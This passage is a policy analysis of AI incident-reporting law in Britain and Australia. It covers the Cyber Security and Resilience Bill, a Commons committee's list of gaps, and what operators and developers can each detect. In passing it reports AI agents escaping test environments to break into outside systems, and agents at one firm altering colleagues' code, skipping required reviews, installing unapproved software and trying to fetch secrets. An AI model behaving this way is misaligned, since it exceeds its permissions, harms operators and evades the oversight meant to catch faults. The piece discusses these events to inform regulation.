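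The review also proposes criminal law reform that could discourage reporting. One option is a "failure to prevent" offence, which a company would commit if its model engaged in harmful conduct and the company hadn't taken reasonable steps to stop it. Suppose a developer reports three near misses in which agents almost escaped a test environment, and then a fourth agent escapes and damages a hospital's records. A prosecutor could use the three reports to show the developer knew about the danger. The parliamentary committee's protection is aimed at regulators' penalties, so ministers would also have to decide whether prosecutors could use the reports. They could follow CIRCIA's approach and protect the reports but not the developer's underlying logs.

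### The British bill

Britain has had cybersecurity rules for its most critical services since 2018. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would toughen them, extend them to data centres and companies that manage other firms' IT, and require reports of serious attacks within 24 hours, according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*.

On October 12 Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, gave a speech at Imperial College London on what the government would do about more autonomous AI. He said it was "likely, if not inevitable" that Britain would suffer a major attack like Australia's. He promised changes to the bill to address loss of control and the reporting of serious incidents and near misses, Infosecurity Magazine reported. In *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, a written statement to Parliament the same day, Narayan (2026) also promised a specialist team for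 major incidents involving agents, and argued that the government could not rely solely on developers to assess the risks of their own models.

The commitments were less firm than the speech. HSF Kramer's *Cyber Monthly Wrap-up (UK, EMEA And The US)* (2026) reports that the government would "explore" strengthening the bill and "look at" near misses, and would work out the details with Parliament, technical experts and operators.

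A week later the government tabled an amendment to help it learn how AI-related cyber incidents happen and stop them from recurring. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reports that secondary legislation, the more detailed rules that ministers make under an act, would follow consultation with industry. The House of Commons considered the Lords' amendments on November 24, and four days later the bill was still going through Parliament, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026).

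In *Cyber security*, an opinion piece for the broadcaster LBC, Miller writes that the new clause would let the government gather information when a "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent causes an incident. When the MP Chi Onwurah asked for an example of what the clause would capture, the minister said he might have to write to her. Miller also objects that a company can't lose oversight it never had. An operator that lets an agent run for months without checking its work might therefore argue that it lost no oversight, although officials most need to question operators of this kind.

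Miller writes that reporting near misses would remain voluntary under the bill. When his firm, HelmGuard, began monitoring its own agents, it found that they had changed colleagues' code, skipped required reviews and brought in unapproved software. One agent tried to fetch secrets from live systems, but the firm's defences stopped it. These actions often came 50 to 100 steps into a task, where nobody would normally have looked. HelmGuard works in AI security and may profit from such worries, but a rule limited to completed incidents would miss attempts like the one it blocked.

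### What an operator can know

Nuala Polo leads British policy at the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches AI and society. She told ITPro that even compulsory reporting might apply only to the "victims", meaning operators of essential services, and not to AI companies (*UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*). She also criticised the speech for offering no new regulatory powers or timetable. The amendment tabled a week later partly addressed the lack of powers, but it didn't clearly require developers to report.

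An operator can report a good deal on its own. If a hospital's AI agent orders twice as much of a drug as the hospital needs, the hospital knows what the agent ordered, which patients the mistake affected and what permissions it had given the agent. It can also check whether its staff wrote a bad instruction.

Finding a fault in the model is much harder. If the agent makes this mistake in 2 per cent of orders, and the hospital repeats the order 20 times on a test system, there is about a 67 per cent chance that all 20 will be correct. The hospital may then blame a passing glitch. A developer that hosts the model and could examine 100,000 similar orders from all its customers would expect to find about 2,000 mistakes. No single hospital could compare that many orders, though the developer may need its customers' permission to do so.

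| Question | Operator | Developer |
|---|---|---|
| Whom did the mistake harm? | Usually knows | Often knows only if the operator tells it |
| Did the operator give the agent too much authority? | Can check | May see only part of the set-up |
| Did an update cause the fault? | Can't easily tell if nobody announced the update | Can compare versions |
| Did the fault appear in tests before release? | Doesn't know unless the developer discloses it | Knows, if it ran a suitable test |
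| Are other operators affected? | Doesn't know | Can search its records if it hosts the model |

An operator is in a worse position when the agent belongs to someone else. Hugging Face detected its intruder in July and reported the breach without knowing that OpenAI's agents were responsible. A British hospital in that situation could report an attack within 24 hours, but not that a developer had lost control of a test.

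In September a parliamentary inquiry reached a similar view about who should be responsible. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) found that developers have far too much freedom to pass liability to the organisations that deploy their systems. Those organisations often have fewer resources and are not in the best position to identify risks. The committee was mainly concerned with harms such as discrimination, but its argument also applies to dangerous faults.

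Britain still has a reason to keep operators' duties, because the hospital's regulator can act before anyone knows the cause. But operators' reports alone might never describe the fault, as in the hypothetical power cut.

### The committee's ten gaps

The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee wants a separate law for developers. On October 13 it questioned former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic who had left over safety concerns, then representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind, and finally the AI Security Institute and government officials, according to *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). The committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on November 18, identifies ten gaps in Britain's arrangements, four of which directly concern early warning.

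The first is access to models. The AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical specialists, and in October the government promised it another £120 million, according to AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. But the institute isn't a regulator. It tests models only with developers' permission, and can't require them to hand over a model before release or act on the results. The earlier American block on foreign testers had shown how quickly that access can end.

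Second, the committee found weak controls on what developers do with models inside their own companies. It wants safeguards to apply during development, as Australia does. A British law that applied only once a model was released would not have covered the Medicare or Hugging Face break-ins.

The third gap is the lack of compulsory reporting of incidents and near misses. The committee heard that existing arrangements were fragmented, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*.

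The fourth is the lack of a power to stop a dangerous system. The committee proposes a new regulator, separate from the institute, that could pause high-risk training and tests, delay or ban a release, and suspend a service whose risks nobody can control. Developers told MPs that they wouldn't release unsafe models. But the evidence showed that they set different safety thresholds and judge for themselves whether they have met them, so one company could honestly call a model safe even if it would fail another company's test.

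Former employees also described commercial pressure, restrictive contracts and financial reasons for staff to keep quiet. People who left over safety may have had worse experiences than those who stayed, so their evidence can't show how common these problems are. The case for the new powers doesn't depend heavily on that evidence, because the institute's lack of legal authority is documented.

A power to suspend services would be disruptive to use. If 50 hospitals relied on a model and the regulator switched it off, all 50 would lose it at once, much as Anthropic's customers did in June. A regulator could limit the disruption by suspending only the dangerous function. For example, it might stop a model from placing orders while still letting doctors ask it questions. Officials would need to know in advance which hospitals use the model and whether they can work without it.

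The committee wants an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session. The closest the government came to replying was on November 30, when Prime Minister Andy Burnham gave evidence to another Commons committee. He proposed international principles under which developers would disclose risks openly and report incidents quickly, and independent experts could check their work, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. He also announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair. Liam Byrne, who chairs the business committee, wrote that Burnham had picked up many of its principles (Byrne, 2026, *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*). But Burnham's proposals didn't commit the government to the committee's bill, and principles for a future agreement don't require any developer to report incidents.

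### Reaching a developer abroad

The business committee notes that firms in the United States and China, outside Britain's jurisdiction, develop most of the leading models. British officials have more leverage over Google DeepMind because its headquarters are in London. To influence the other developers, a government has to find something within its reach that they want or own.

Australia's proposal relies on foreign developers wanting to keep access to its market. Suppose a foreign developer makes $100 million a year in profit from Australian customers and has $30 million of assets in the country. If the regulator fines it $200 million, a court can seize the assets, but payment of the other $170 million depends largely on whether the developer wants to stay. It would probably pay, because it would earn that sum back in about 20 months. A developer with no local assets and $5 million a year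 in Australian profit would need 40 years to earn back the same fine, so it would leave.

Such a departure could still leave Australia exposed. An agent on a test computer in California can break into an Australian website whether or not its developer sells anything in Australia. OpenAI would fall under the proposed law because it does business in Australia, but a developer that has no business there might not. Open-weight models are even harder to regulate because people can keep using copies after the developer has left the market.

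Governments can also influence AI developers by regulating their data centres. OpenAI is involved in a huge data centre on the edge of Sydney. The Australian parliamentary committee also wants large AI facilities to be licensed, although it was concerned with power, water and location and did not specify who would need a licence. Parliament could make incident reporting a condition of the licence. If the condition were too onerous, the developer could build in another country, which limits how much Australia can require.

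A third route is to regulate operators. Britain could bar essential services from using a model unless its developer had agreed by contract to report serious faults to them and to a regulator. A single water company has little bargaining power with a developer, but hospitals, banks and utilities would have more if they all had to require the same contract term. Operators are already subject to British law, so this route needs less cooperation from abroad. It would not help if an agent attacked a hospital from the test environment of a developer that sells no services to British operators.

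Cooperation between governments could also reduce the burden. The Australian committee wants evaluators to work inside developers with "employee-like access", and suggests that a company training models offshore could meet this requirement through the international network of AI safety institutes. One team in San Francisco could then serve several countries. But this would need American cooperation, and President Trump has dismissed the need for international guardrails. The American institute receives only about $10 million a year, an eighth of the British institute's budget, according to Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). Burnham hopes for a "Manchester Compact" on AI at the G20 summit in November 2027, a year after Australia's announcement.

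Both countries also have to consider that they could lose access to models in a dispute. The Australian committee heard that foreign export controls and suppliers' decisions can cut off access, even between close allies. A threat to ban a developer is less convincing when the country's own banks and hospitals have no substitute for its models. The committee recommends helping local organisations adapt open-weight models. This would reduce the dependence on suppliers, but more operators would then be using models that no developer monitors.

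### The case for narrow definitions

Companies that would have to comply, or that sell to those that would, want tight definitions. Carla Baker of the security company Palo Alto Networks welcomed the British plans for incident reporting but warned against "heavy-handed regulation" that would hurt Britain's competitiveness. Neal Swaelens, who runs Manifold Security, thinks the success of compulsory reporting depends on which organisations it covers and how the law defines "frontier" and "incident". He also wants companies to monitor agents as they run.

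The volume of reports is a good reason for narrow definitions. Suppose 500 operators each find ten minor rule breaches by their agents every week, such as the skipped code reviews at HelmGuard. That is 260,000 reports a year. At 15 minutes each, reading them would take officials 65,000 hours, or roughly a year of full-time work for 40 people. They would spend most of that time on events the operators had already fixed, which could delay them in reading a serious report.

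Clear limits also help a developer that sells the same model in 30 countries. If each country sets its own threshold, the developer needs 30 legal opinions before it can decide whom to notify. Unusual rules hurt small markets most, because a developer may release a model there last or not at all. A separate concern is that each new group of independent evaluators with access to a model adds another way for trade secrets or weights to leak.

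These are reasons to limit which events need an urgent report, but a small event can still reveal a serious fault. Albanese called the direct effects of the Medicare break-in minor, and Mayger reports that the agent didn't reach sensitive personal data. Australia could save developers trouble by copying the definition that California, New York and Illinois share. But nobody was hurt in the Medicare case, so a reporting law with that definition might not cover the incident that prompted it.
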